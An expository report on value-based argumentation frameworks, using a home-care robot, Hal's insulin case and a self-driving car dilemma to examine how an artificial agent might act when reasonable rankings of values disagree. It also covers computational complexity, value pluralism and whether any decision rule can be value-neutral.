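# How an artificial agent should act when no moral argument is accepted under every value ordering

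## Value orderings, and how the same arguments give different verdicts

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law developed value-based argumentation in the early 2000s as a way of modelling disputes. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which conflict, and labels each argument with the value it serves, such as safety or liberty. People who rank those values differently can reach different conclusions without anyone having made a mistake. This is a fairly uncontroversial picture of human disagreement, but it becomes awkward when an artificial agent has to act on it, because two reasonable rankings may call for opposite actions and the agent can take only one.

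An invented case shows the awkwardness. A home-care robot sees a resident fall. She is unhurt, and she asks the robot to tell no one. Later her daughter, who pays for the robot, asks how her mother has been. Three arguments bear on the answer:

- T: tell the daughter, because a second fall could be worse (safety).
- K1: do not tell her, because facts about the mother's health are the mother's to share (privacy).
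- K2: do not tell her, because the mother is competent and has decided (autonomy).

All three are decent arguments. Someone could see the point of every one of them and still have to choose.

### Attack and defeat

In this literature, an argument is a reason for a claim or an action, and a value is a good that people want for its own sake. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, give liberty, equality and fraternity as the model examples and warn against confusing a value with a number that measures how strong or probable an argument is. The label "safety" identifies the value T appeals to but not how good an argument T is.

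Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* connects arguments with values through a template: in circumstances R we should perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which will realise a goal G, which will promote a value V. In T, the mother has fallen (R), so the robot should tell the daughter (A), who will then know (S) and can take steps against a second fall (G), which promotes safety (V). The template comes with a list of questions that a critic can raise, seventeen in its longer version, and these generate the conflicts. One is whether the action has a side effect that damages some other value. Telling the daughter exposes what the mother wanted private and overrides her decision, so K1 and K2 each attack T. Another is whether the action rules out one that would promote some other value. Silence rules out the warning, so T attacks K1 and K2. K1 and K2 do not attack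 each other, because both recommend silence.

An attack, then, is a conflict directed at an argument. In the older theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, that is nearly the whole story: arguments are points, attacks are arrows between them, and an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, changed this by letting some attacks fail. His formal object, the value-based argumentation framework, has five parts:

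VAF = ⟨Ar, att, V, val, P⟩

Ar is the set of arguments, att the set of attacks, V the set of values, val the function that gives each argument its value, and P the set of audiences, where an audience is a ranking of the values. In the robot case, Ar is {T, K1, K2}, att contains four attacks (T on K1, K1 on T, T on K2, K2 on T), V is {safety, privacy, autonomy}, and P contains the six possible rankings of these values.

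Defeat is an attack that succeeds, and whether it succeeds depends on the audience:

> X defeats Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the idea with Sarah, who cannot afford both a new car and a holiday. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but Sarah prefers the holiday, so the attack fails and she keeps the car she has. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same attack succeeds. The definition requires only that the audience not prefer the attacked argument's value. An argument therefore always defeats one it attacks if both serve the same value or if the audience has not ranked their values.

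### The six orderings

For an audience that ranks privacy first, safety second and autonomy last, K1 defeats T, and T's attack on K1 fails. T defeats K2, and K2's attack on T fails, because this audience ranks safety above autonomy. This defeat doesn't rule K2 out, because of how the framework puts a whole position together.

A set of arguments is conflict-free for an audience if no member defeats another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated by some member of the set. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if any arguments were added, so it represents as large a position as the audience can hold together and defend.

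For this audience, {K1} is admissible because nothing defeats K1. {K2} is not admissible, because T defeats K2 and K2 does not defeat T. {K1, K2} is admissible because K1 defeats T. Adding T would introduce a conflict, so {K1, K2} is the preferred extension. This audience accepts the argument from autonomy even though it cares about autonomy least, because it cares enough about privacy for K1 to defeat the only objection.

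The same procedure gives a verdict for every ordering:

| Ordering, highest value first | Attacks that succeed | Accepted | The robot should |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety, privacy, autonomy | T on K1, T on K2 | T | tell |
| safety, autonomy, privacy | T on K1, T on K2 | T | tell |
| privacy, safety, autonomy | K1 on T, T on K2 | K1, K2 | keep quiet |
| privacy, autonomy, safety | K1 on T, K2 on T | K1, K2 | keep quiet |
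| autonomy, safety, privacy | K2 on T, T on K1 | K1, K2 | keep quiet |
| autonomy, privacy, safety | K1 on T, K2 on T | K1, K2 | keep quiet |

T survives in the two orderings that put safety first, and K1 and K2 survive in the other four. How the audience ranks privacy against autonomy never makes any difference. The only thing that does is whether safety comes out on top. (Whether a tally of four against two should carry any weight with the robot is a separate question.)

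An argument is objectively accepted if every audience accepts it, and indefensible if no audience does. An argument is subjectively accepted if at least one audience accepts it, but the term is more useful for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject, so this report uses it that way from here on. In the robot case, all three arguments are subjectively accepted, and they support incompatible actions. This is an impasse, because no argument that would settle what to do is accepted under every ordering.

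The robot's case is in a sense set up to leave no argument accepted under every value ordering, because no two of its arguments share a value. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) covers frameworks of this kind. Any audience that ranks an argument's value highest accepts that argument, and any audience that ranks an attacker's value highest rejects the argument it attacks. So only unattacked arguments are objectively accepted, and the robot has none. Kim and colleagues, who study computational difficulty, call these frameworks "not very interesting", but they matter for designing the robot because practical dilemmas commonly involve one consideration per value. When arguments do share values, an attacked argument can sometimes hold under every ordering, as in Bench-Capon's example of Hal, a diabetic who takes Carla's insulin to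 save his own life.

### One ordering, one verdict

Each row of the table has exactly one set of accepted arguments, which follows from a general result. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon proved that every audience has a single, non-empty preferred extension as long as the framework has no single-valued cycle. A cycle is a chain of attacks that leads back to where it started, and it is single-valued if all its arguments serve the same value.

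The proof is that in any cycle with at least two values, some argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a different value. That value ranks higher, so the attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The same happens in every other cycle, so no cycles remain once the failed attacks are removed.

Without cycles, the arguments can be sorted without making any choices. At least one argument must have no defeaters, so it is IN, and everything it defeats is OUT. Any argument whose defeaters are all OUT is then IN, and these steps repeat until every argument has a mark. The robot case has two cycles, T with K1 and T with K2, and each contains two values. For the audience that ranks privacy first, then safety, then autonomy, the only remaining defeats are K1 over T and T over K2, so K1 is IN, T is OUT, and K2 is IN.

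The result requires an audience that ranks every value against every other, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson define audiences as total orders of this kind. If an audience did not rank the three values, all four attacks would succeed, and {T} and {K1, K2} would both be preferred extensions.

It also needs the condition about cycles, which is easier to break than it looks. Suppose someone adds a fourth argument, K3: do not tell the daughter, because the mother will hide her next fall if she learns that the robot reports on her, and hidden falls are the dangerous ones. K3 and T both serve safety and attack each other, so no ranking of values can decide between them. An audience that puts safety first now has two preferred extensions, {T} and {K1, K2, K3}, and no single verdict. Bench-Capon regarded single-valued cycles as a sure sign of flawed reasoning and thought that people should resolve them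 before putting forward their practical arguments. That seems too strong. A daughter who cared only about her mother's safety could be torn between T and K3 without having reasoned badly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson later used an example that contains such a cycle. Trevor and Katie are travelling from Liverpool to Paris, and one argument from avoiding boredom favours both taking the train while another favours both taking the plane. Trevor, who ranks company over speed and speed over comfort, ends up with two preferred extensions. In the example, he resolves this by noticing that flying also gets him there faster, which in effect lets a lower value break the tie.

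In Dung's theory, a credulous reasoner accepts an argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts an argument only if it belongs to all of them. Without values, the robot case has two preferred extensions, {T} and {K1, K2}, so a credulous reasoner accepts every argument and a sceptical one accepts none. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that the theory allows either side of a dilemma and gives no reason to choose one over the other. Once an audience supplies a value ordering, only one preferred extension is left, so credulous and sceptical reasoners accept the same arguments.

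The agent must still choose among orderings. A sceptical stance, in this second sense, means acting only on arguments that every ordering accepts, and a credulous stance means treating any option that some ordering accepts as permitted. The two senses agree in the robot case, which makes them easy to confuse, but Bench-Capon showed that they can differ in a framework of three arguments. Let A attack B and B attack C, where A serves one value (red) and B and C serve another (blue). Without values, A and C are sceptically accepted, since A defeats B. But for an audience that prefers blue to red, B survives A's attack and defeats C. So C is sceptically accepted over extensions but not over orderings. Now let C attack A as well. Without values, the three arguments form a cycle of attacks and the only preferred extension is empty. Yet every audience still accepts A, because either A's value protects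 it from C, or B survives and defeats C.

Recent work on autonomous agents uses "credulously acceptable" and "sceptically acceptable" in a different sense. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, models one agent with its own priorities, a garden sprinkler that weighs keeping the plants watered against saving water. An option is credulously acceptable if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is sceptically acceptable, roughly, if it does well by every value for which there is an acceptable argument. When it rains, switching on is credulously acceptable and staying off is sceptically acceptable, because the garden gets wet either way and staying off also saves water. These definitions use only the agent's own value ordering, so people with other orderings could still reject a sceptically acceptable option.

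### Why the orderings differ, and why the facts should not

The different verdicts matter mainly if more than one of the six value orderings is reasonable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought so, for philosophical reasons they took from two writers.

Chaim Perelman came to the theory of argument from jurisprudence. In *The New Rhetoric*, he and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca claimed that the acceptability of an argument depends partly on its audience. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote later, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation", but because they disagree about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what the values mean and how to read the facts. The parties to a lawsuit appeal to different values, and the judge looks to the values that the legislature meant to protect. The framework takes the word "audience" from Perelman and uses it to mean a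 ranking of values.

Bench-Capon's stock example is income tax. One person wants to raise it for the sake of equality, and another opposes the rise for the sake of enterprise. Each can accept the other's forecast and agree that the other's goal is good, and they will still vote differently. Bench-Capon and Atkinson add that the same policy may need different arguments for different listeners. When Margaret Thatcher's party cut income tax for high earners in the 1980s, the argument that people deserve to keep what they earn was well received at party conferences, where the listeners were mostly high earners. The wider public needed a different argument, that the benefits would trickle down.

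Perelman's observation doesn't explain why disagreement about action differs from disagreement about facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain the difference using the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world. The world has only one actual history, so a question about what happened has a right answer, and enough information should settle it. When deciding what to do, people aim to make the world fit what they want, and those who want different things will choose different futures from the many possible ones. Searle concluded that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree about action because their values and interests differ. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the US Supreme Court as an example. Almost a fifth of its decisions between 2000 and 2018 went five to four, with the dissenters publishing their reasons, and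 nobody takes these splits as evidence that the four dissenters cannot reason.

An earlier proposal was meant to preserve Searle's distinction within Dung's theory by requiring sceptical acceptance for arguments about facts and only credulous acceptance for arguments about action. Bench-Capon and Atkinson agree that this accounts for the existence of a choice, but they object that it does not help explain the choice a person makes or predict their next choice from the last.

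If Searle is right, logic and agreed facts do not pick out an ordering, but something else might, and some orderings may still be better than others. Most people would think that an ordering that put the mother's privacy above her survival was wrong, not merely different. Bench-Capon's framework doesn't try to settle whether some orderings are better than others. He assumes that every value in it is worth promoting and asks only about relative weight. An agent that acts on other people's behalf faces a further difficulty. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne write in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* that the acceptability of an argument for action depends on the values of the agent to whom it is directed, as well as on what is true. That agent is Sarah in her own case, but in the robot's case it could be the mother, the daughter, or the robot itself.

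If factual arguments competed on the same footing as the rest, an audience could defeat an unwelcome fact by ranking its value low. The framework prevents this by giving factual arguments their own value, truth, and admitting only audiences that rank truth first. If there is a train strike, Katie cannot go to Paris by train, however much she prefers comfort to speed. Bench-Capon's reason is that denying facts means giving up rational argument for wishful thinking. In the robot case, truth would be a fourth value. Four values have 24 orderings, but only six rank truth first, and these are the original six with truth added at the top.

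Some facts can end the robot's impasse. Suppose the mother's doctor already knows about the fall and has dealt with the risk, so telling the daughter would not make the mother safer. This argument serves truth and defeats T for every audience. K1 and K2 are then accepted under all six orderings, and the robot keeps quiet without anyone having to rank the values. Other facts only change what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new medicine has left the mother confused and not competent to decide today. That defeats K2 for every audience, but T and K1 still attack each other, and the verdict now depends on whether safety outranks privacy, which it does in three of the six orderings.

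Putting truth first does not help when the facts are in doubt. Two factual arguments that contradict each other both serve truth, so they form a single-valued cycle, and the audience again has two extensions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon face this problem in a debate about speed cameras, where it is disputed whether motorists would slow down and whether slower driving would reduce deaths. They choose the answers that seem reasonable on the evidence before they consider the values, and they note that other answers would have led to a different position. The robot case as first described does not need this step, because nobody in it disputes that the mother fell, that she is unhurt and that she asked for silence.

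## Checking that no conclusion holds under every ordering

The robot reached its impasse by considering only three arguments and two options. Whoever chose those arguments left out anything the mother's doctor or her neighbour might have added. With a longer list, all six orderings might have agreed. So the robot first has to find out whether they still disagree when the case is described more fully. This is hard because a single addition can reverse the answer.

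### Hal and Carla

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses, he rushes to Carla's house, finds her out, goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her anything? Bench-Capon models the dispute with two values, life and property, and six arguments:

- a: a person may use someone else's property to save his own life (life).
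- b: whoever infringes another's property rights must make good the loss (property).
- c: Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty (life).
- d: starvation is no defence to theft, even theft of food (property).
- e: Carla is diabetic too, and Hal endangers her life by using her supply (life).
- f: nobody should save his own life by endangering someone else's (life).

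Argument b attacks a. It also attacks e, because replacing the insulin removes the danger to Carla. Argument c attacks b. Arguments d and f attack c, and a attacks both d and f. Argument e attacks a.

An audience that ranks life first accepts e, because property arguments cannot defeat life arguments. Argument e then defeats a, since both serve life. Nothing else attacks d or f, so they stand too, and f defeats c. This leaves b undefeated, so the audience accepts b, d, e and f. An audience that ranks property first accepts b because c's attack on it fails. Argument b then defeats a and e, so d and f stand and defeat c. Arguments b, d and f therefore hold under both orderings, and Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. People who put life first accept this rule about property because another argument from life defeats Hal's claim.

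Now suppose Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, so argument e drops out. For the life-first audience, nothing defeats a, and a defeats d and f. That leaves c undefeated, and c defeats b. This audience therefore accepts a and c, while the property-first audience still accepts b, d and f, so no argument is accepted by both.

Bench-Capon added three arguments because the life-first position seems to allow anyone who is starving to steal, provided the victim is not starving too. Argument g is that some other diabetic may depend on Carla's stock (life), and it attacks a. Argument h is that Carla is well stocked and can meet any foreseeable demand (a fact), and it attacks g. Argument k is that Hal cannot know this, because she may have let her stocks run down, and it attacks h. Argument b attacks g as well as e. Bench-Capon works out the first, second and last rows below, and the same procedure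 gives the two in between.

| Arguments in play | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first | Accepted under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla diabetic: a to f | b, d, e, f | b, d, f | b, d, f |
| Carla a pharmacist: e removed | a, c | b, d, f | none |
| g added | b, d, f, g | b, d, f | b, d, f |
| g and h added | a, c, h | b, d, f, h | h |
| g, h and k added | b, d, f, g, k | b, d, f, k | b, d, f, k |

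The answer changes with every row. Bench-Capon contends that the last row represents the reasonable position. He may be right, but that position depends on k, which is about what Hal could know while he was in Carla's house. A judge who asks a year later whether anyone was in fact endangered has some reason to leave k out, which returns her to the impasse in the fourth row.

Whether a conclusion holds under every ordering can depend on how the case is modelled. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) models the diabetic version again, with four arguments. One is that Hal will die without the insulin, while the threat to Carla is only potential. It defeats the argument that he endangers her, which does not attack it in return. As a result, Hal's privilege to take the insulin holds under both orderings, and his duty to replace it holds only when property ranks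 first. In the 2002 model, the duty held under both orderings and the privilege under neither. The two models have the same people and values but differ in which arguments attack which.

### Agreement that does not choose an action

The audiences share no argument in the robot's case, or in the pharmacist's case before Bench-Capon's additions. This is an impasse without common ground. In an impasse with common ground, some arguments are accepted under every ordering, but none of them settles what to do. In the fourth row of the table, for example, all the audiences accept that Carla is well stocked, but they disagree about Hal.

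Jeromela (2019), in *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, works through a larger one. A self-driving car is in a tunnel with one lane in each direction. In the other lane are a motorcycle and, behind it, a car whose drunk driver suddenly swerves across. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver will die. If it changes lanes, it will kill the motorcyclist and save the other two. Jeromela uses two values, consequentialism and deontology. (These are families of moral theory and only stand in for values here.) He starts with seven arguments:

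- a: the car must never take an action that kills a road user, so it should stay in its lane (deontology).
- b: the car should change lanes if fewer people will die (consequentialism).
- c: staying in lane kills someone as well, namely the passenger (deontology).
- d: the passenger would die through inaction, and an action that directly kills is much worse (deontology).
- e: the car should protect its own passenger, or people will stop buying safer cars (consequentialism).
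- f: sparing the drunk driver lets him cause another accident (consequentialism).
- g: that accident is uncertain, and the motorcyclist's death is not (consequentialism).

Arguments a and b attack each other, c attacks a, d attacks c, e attacks d, b attacks e, f attacks b, and g attacks f. The consequentialist audience accepts b, d and g, and the deontological audience accepts a, d, e and g. Both accept d and g, but one would change lanes and the other would stay. Jeromela then adds ten more arguments, some of them about the law, anti-lock brakes and harvesting a healthy person's organs. Both audiences now accept seven arguments instead of two, including that the lawful action is not always the right one and that anti-lock brakes are a poor analogy. They still disagree about whether to change lanes.

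An agent that asks only whether any argument is objectively accepted will get the wrong answer in the tunnel case. It has to ask whether the arguments that would settle the choice, here a and b, are objectively accepted. What the audiences agree on is still useful because it limits the reasons anyone can give. Neither audience accepts f, so the car's maker could not defend staying in lane to either one by saying that it kept a drunk driver off the road.

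### Facts, then missing arguments, then new options

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's template for practical arguments comes with a list of critics' questions, which works well as a checklist and has a sensible order.

The agent should check the facts first, because an established fact can defeat an argument under every value ordering. It should check whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated consequences, and whether these would achieve the goal. It can run the calculation once for each possible answer and pursue only the facts that change the result. If nobody knows what the mother tripped on, the robot can ignore the question, since the six verdicts are the same either way. But it should find out from a record or a person whether her doctor has already dealt with the risk of a second fall, because one of the two answers ends the impasse.

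The agent should also check that an argument labelled as a fact is one. One of Jeromela's added arguments, p, is that the car could avoid a direct collision by driving into the tunnel wall, and it attacks both a and b. Another, q, is that choosing a wall is no different from choosing a lane, since the consequences and moral implications are the same, and it defeats p. Jeromela treats both as factual. But whether two acts have the same moral implications is hardly a question of fact, and people who rank values differently may well disagree about it. The label matters because without q, p would defeat a and b for every audience, leaving the wall as the only option.

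The agent should next look for missing arguments by again asking the questions that set T against K1 and K2. It should also ask whether the action promotes some other value, and whether it has a side effect that damages the value it serves. This last question is the most likely to resolve an impasse, because an attack between arguments with the same value succeeds under every ordering. It produces arguments e and g in Hal's case, where an act meant to save one life puts another at risk, and K3, the argument about hidden falls in the robot's case. A designer who wrote only one argument for each value would have missed all three.

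The search for other options comes last, because each new one has to go back through the other two checks. The agent looks for another action that would have the same consequences, reach the same goal or promote the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon search systematically by listing every action available in a situation and marking the values that each promotes or damages. They apply this method to the puzzle of a farmer who must cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that takes only one of them at a time. Five of the six moves in their model are available at the start, and only rowing the chicken across promotes a value without damaging one that the farmer ranks higher. The method can miss options that aren't on the list, such as tying up the dog.

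The robot could offer to dial the doctor for the mother. This promotes safety, she can refuse, and the daughter learns nothing from it. None of K1, K2 and T counts against the offer, so all six orderings should accept it. The impasse then has common ground where it had none, but the robot must still decide whether to answer the daughter's question about how her mother has been. If the mother accepts, the offer might do more than add common ground, because the fact that defeats T becomes true if the doctor then deals with the risk. If she declines, the disagreement about the daughter's question remains.

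Searching can't prove that no option has been overlooked, so a finding of impasse is always provisional. How long to keep searching depends on how much harm a delay would do. A robot with a daughter on the phone has perhaps a few seconds and a car in a tunnel has less, so most of the search must happen before the agent is deployed.

### Changing the answer with one argument

The checks add arguments in good faith, but someone who dislikes the result can add them just to change it. For disputes with two values, Bench-Capon advises that a party whose argument has failed need not concede, because it can always add another, and the structure of the dispute shows where. If every audience accepts an argument, an unanswered attack that serves the same value will defeat it for all of them. An unanswered attack that serves a different value will only divide the audiences, since the argument survives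 for those that rank its own value higher.

In the robot's case, suppose K3 attacks T but T does not attack K3. Then K3 defeats T under all six orderings, and every ordering recommends silence. In the earlier version, the two attacked each other, which left the safety-first audiences undecided. The wording of both arguments is the same in the two versions. The only difference is whether the person drawing up the dispute thought the danger of a second fall answered the danger of a hidden one. The daughter can respond with the factual claim that her mother has reported every fall so far. If that is true, it defeats K3, and the original impasse returns.

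Introducing a new value can also create an impasse. Suppose the doctor has dealt with the risk, so that every ordering recommends silence. The daughter now argues that she pays for the robot and is owed an honest account, which appeals to fair dealing. Her argument and the arguments for silence attack each other. Fair dealing ranks above both privacy and autonomy in eight of the 24 orderings, and under those the robot should tell her. Any argument other than a fact can be challenged this way, because some ordering will always put the new value on top. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's list includes the question of whether the value is legitimate. That question would exclude the daughter's convenience, for example, but not fair dealing, which most people would recognise as a value, so the impasse she has created is genuine.

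So an agent can't simply refuse late arguments. It can ask the same questions about each one, whoever offers it, and give the other side a chance to reply before it recalculates. If it stopped listening as soon as it had an answer it could act on, whoever spoke last would decide the case.

### What it costs to check every ordering

Once the list of arguments is settled, finding which arguments are accepted under a single ordering takes time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, according to Dunne and Bench-Capon. Checking every ordering can take much longer because a set of n values has n! strict orderings, which is 120 for five values and 3,628,800 for ten.

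Checking every ordering of ten values now seems practical, although Kim and colleagues call it impractical. If a dispute has 300 arguments and attacks in total, and a computer performs a billion simple steps a second, the check takes about a second for ten values, four or five days for fifteen, and about 23,000 years for twenty. An agent with a handful of values can therefore check every ordering and be certain of the result. Its real difficulties concern facts, arguments and options.

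For larger numbers of values, there is probably no fast method that always works. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether at least one ordering accepts an argument is NP-complete. A proposed ordering is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. They also proved that deciding whether every ordering accepts an argument is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample, an ordering that rejects the argument, is quick to check.

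The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a dispute. In the puzzle, each variable is true or false, and each of many clauses needs at least one of its three conditions to hold. The dispute has a pair of values for every variable, and ranking one value above the other sets the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes an objection to one target argument, and the objection fails only if the ranking satisfies one of the clause's conditions. The target is therefore accepted under some ordering exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof of the second result adds an argument that only the target attacks. This added argument is accepted under every ordering exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

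Kim and colleagues showed that both questions stay hard even when no more than two arguments share a value and only one attack in the whole dispute is between arguments with the same value. They also found classes of disputes for which the questions are easy. If the graph linking any two arguments that attack each other or share a value is close to a tree, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the dispute.

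An agent with many values has simpler ways to reduce the work. An argument's status depends only on the arguments that attack it, the arguments that attack those, and so on. If an agent recognises twenty values but only five appear among these arguments, it has 120 orderings to check. It can also check only the orderings held by the people concerned. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that real disputes, such as a particular legal case, have few audiences even when they have many values. The agent may not even need these people's complete rankings. If the mother and the daughter both put privacy above safety, silence follows for both, wherever they rank autonomy. Acceptance by two people is much weaker than acceptance under every ordering, so an agent that relies on it should name the people it checked.

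As a last resort, the agent can try a sample of orderings, which can prove an impasse but cannot rule one out. To prove one, the agent must find, for each argument that would settle the matter, an ordering under which it is rejected. Two orderings are enough for the robot, because K1 and K2 are rejected when safety comes first and T is rejected when privacy comes first. If an agent with twenty values tries a million orderings and finds one under which an argument is rejected, it knows that the argument is not accepted under every ordering. If it finds none, the argument might still be rejected under an ordering it did not try.

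## What value pluralism requires, and how a decision rule can hide a value choice

An agent that finds that the orderings disagree still needs a rule for acting, and which rules make sense depends on why they disagree. One of the robot's six orderings may be correct, although nobody knows which. Several may be reasonable and none correct. Or it may not matter which is correct, because the mother and the daughter each have a right to their own view and the robot has to be fair to both. People who defend a decision rule often shift between these explanations, but a rule that makes sense under one can be pointless under another.

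### Several values and no single ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines the view as the claim that there are many different moral values, which do not reduce to each other or to a single "supervalue" such as happiness. Monists think there is only one ultimate value, such as well-being, and that safety, privacy and autonomy matter only for what they add to it. For a monist, the robot's question has an answer in principle, even if nobody can calculate it.

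That definition allows a pluralist to think that safety, privacy and autonomy are separate values and that safety always comes first. Isaiah Berlin, the political theorist with whom most modern discussions begin, also rejected such a fixed ranking. He called values incommensurable, which according to *Ethical Pluralism* meant that no single standard ranks them all or determines which to choose in a particular case. The pluralism that makes the robot's decision difficult combines both claims, that there are several basic values and that no single ranking of them is correct for every case.

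People can still reason about such choices. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we can weigh two considerations without a third thing to measure them by, and he called the assumption that we can't "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". A council can weigh the look of a bridge against its cost without converting either into the other. Ruth Chang calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds between them, so incommensurable things can still be comparable. Value-based argumentation already makes this kind of comparison, since an audience ranks safety above privacy without saying by how much.

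So a pluralist can believe that the robot's case has a right answer, which a wise person would see. Many do, and they call this ability practical wisdom, after Aristotle. One worry, raised in the encyclopedia, is that this sounds like magic, and it is certainly little help to someone who has to write down in advance what the robot should do. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, reads Berlin as making a stronger claim and concludes that there is no right weighting to know. If so, no amount of wisdom or data would reveal the ordering that the robot ought to use. But pluralism doesn't require this conclusion, because each case could have a right answer even if no single ranking gives the right answer in all of them.

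Pluralists also have an explanation of regret. Williams and Michael Stocker argued that a person can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up, because the better option does not contain what the worse one offered. Even if the robot is right to keep quiet, the daughter has lost a chance to help. Thomas Hurka replies that a monist can explain regret too, since if ten units of pleasure go to B instead of five to A, A has still missed out. That explains why someone might feel sorry for A, but on the monist's own account nothing of moral importance has been lost. On the pluralist's account, the robot has some reason to make up for the loss whatever it decides. For example, it could keep quiet about the fall and still suggest a handrail.

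### Relativism and fair terms

Relativists hold, roughly, that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. Pluralism does not imply relativism, as the encyclopedia points out, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI designed to support human flourishing, makes the same distinction. The difference matters when someone proposes a terrible ordering of values. A pluralist can say that putting the mother's privacy above her survival is a mistake, while a relativist can say only that it is a mistake by some people's standards.

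A pluralist therefore works with a set of reasonable orderings, and somebody has to decide which ones belong in it. That decision can settle the case before any decision rule is applied. For example, the robot's maker might consider it unreasonable to put safety first, because this is paternalistic towards competent adults. The remaining four orderings all favour silence, so there is no longer an impasse.

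Reasonable disagreement, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, means that citizens who reason well and in good faith will still differ about how to live. The question is what they may do to one another while they disagree. This is a claim about people, and it doesn't depend on whether there are many values. Someone who thinks only safety matters can accept that she has no business forcing her view on others. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, quotes him asking whether, without moral agreement, there is "a fair way to decide what principles AI should align with". Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles.

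One version of this approach borrows Rawls's veil of ignorance. The designer works out what people would choose for the robot if they did not know whether they would be the mother or the daughter. Robinson doubts that this removes the disagreement, because people can dispute what anyone would choose behind the veil and how much a hypothetical choice matters when most actual people want something else.

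### When a bet on the right ordering makes sense

Robinson compares three disagreements. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. There is a fact of the matter, and what each believes is evidence about it. Carla wants to spend the holiday skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. No fact makes one better, so they need a fair compromise. Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Robinson assumes that one of them is right. Even so, she argues, it is not obvious whether to treat their dispute like the cinema, with their views as evidence, or like the holiday, with their views as claims to satisfy. (A third approach is to apply a moral theory and largely ignore who thinks what, which is hard to defend when the dispute is about which theory to apply.)

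Treating the robot's case like the cinema case assumes moral uncertainty, meaning that one ordering is correct but the robot does not know which. If the robot gives each of the six orderings a probability of one sixth, silence has a two-thirds chance of being right and telling has a one-third chance. Ignoring how bad each mistake would be, silence is the better choice.

If no ordering is correct, the same calculation is hard to interpret, because one sixth can't be the probability that a given ordering is correct. The fractions could instead stand for the share of people who hold each ordering. Fairness to those people might be a good reason to give the fractions weight, but the robot would then have to find out what people think instead of dividing by six. Robinson acknowledges in a footnote that if there are no moral facts, compromise solutions may be the only ones that make sense.

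She also offers a reply in defence of the bet. Someone who values both health and taste will choose meals that do well on both. Someone who thinks that only one of them matters, but isn't sure which, will choose the same meals to be safe. So an agent that hedges between moral views may behave just like a pluralist. This works when some option does well on both values, as the robot's offer to dial the doctor does. When the daughter asks how her mother has been, no option does. An agent that has to give something up will match the pluralist only if its probabilities happen to agree with the pluralist's judgement of what matters more.

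Robinson also points out that a morally uncertain agent can be uncertain about pluralism itself, which seems to be an advantage. But if the robot is 50% confident that no value ordering is correct, it has no verdict from that half of its confidence to weigh against the rest. It must either ignore pluralism or make up a verdict for it.

### Is any rule neutral?

If no ordering is known to be right, the robot might look for a rule that takes no side. There is a short argument that it won't find one:

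1. The agent will do something. Silence, delay and refusal all count.
2. In an impasse, every option open to the agent is one that some ordering rejects.
3. Whatever rule the agent follows, it ends up with one of those options.
4. So in an impasse, every rule leads to an outcome that some ordering rejects.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it is easy to forget when the agent mostly talks. *Justice After Identity* (2026) includes the complaint that language models may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". Someone's interests still yield when a model does this. If the robot tells the daughter that her mother is "doing as well as can be expected", the daughter still doesn't know about the fall.

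Premise 2 needs more care because it is about options, while an impasse is about arguments. Suppose the only two arguments are that the robot should keep quiet because the mother should decide whom to tell (autonomy), and that it should keep quiet because her doctor should decide (safety). These arguments attack each other, so neither is accepted under every ordering. But each ordering accepts one of them, and both support keeping quiet. The premise holds only when the orderings disagree about which option to choose, as they do in the original case, where four orderings reject telling and two reject silence.

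The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't show that every rule imposes values. Spizzirri comes close to claiming that it does. He considers systems that keep several objectives separate and find the options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. When such a system acts, he argues, it must choose among these options by an implicit weighting, by arbitrary tie-breaking or by asking a human each time. His example is a content moderator that can track free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, but must either remove a post or leave it up. Of the three methods, only the implicit weighting ranks any values. A coin toss also leads to an outcome that some ordering rejects, but it doesn't rank safety above privacy or privacy above safety. Spizzirri's objection to tie-breaking is instead that the system can no longer be called aligned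 with anyone's values.

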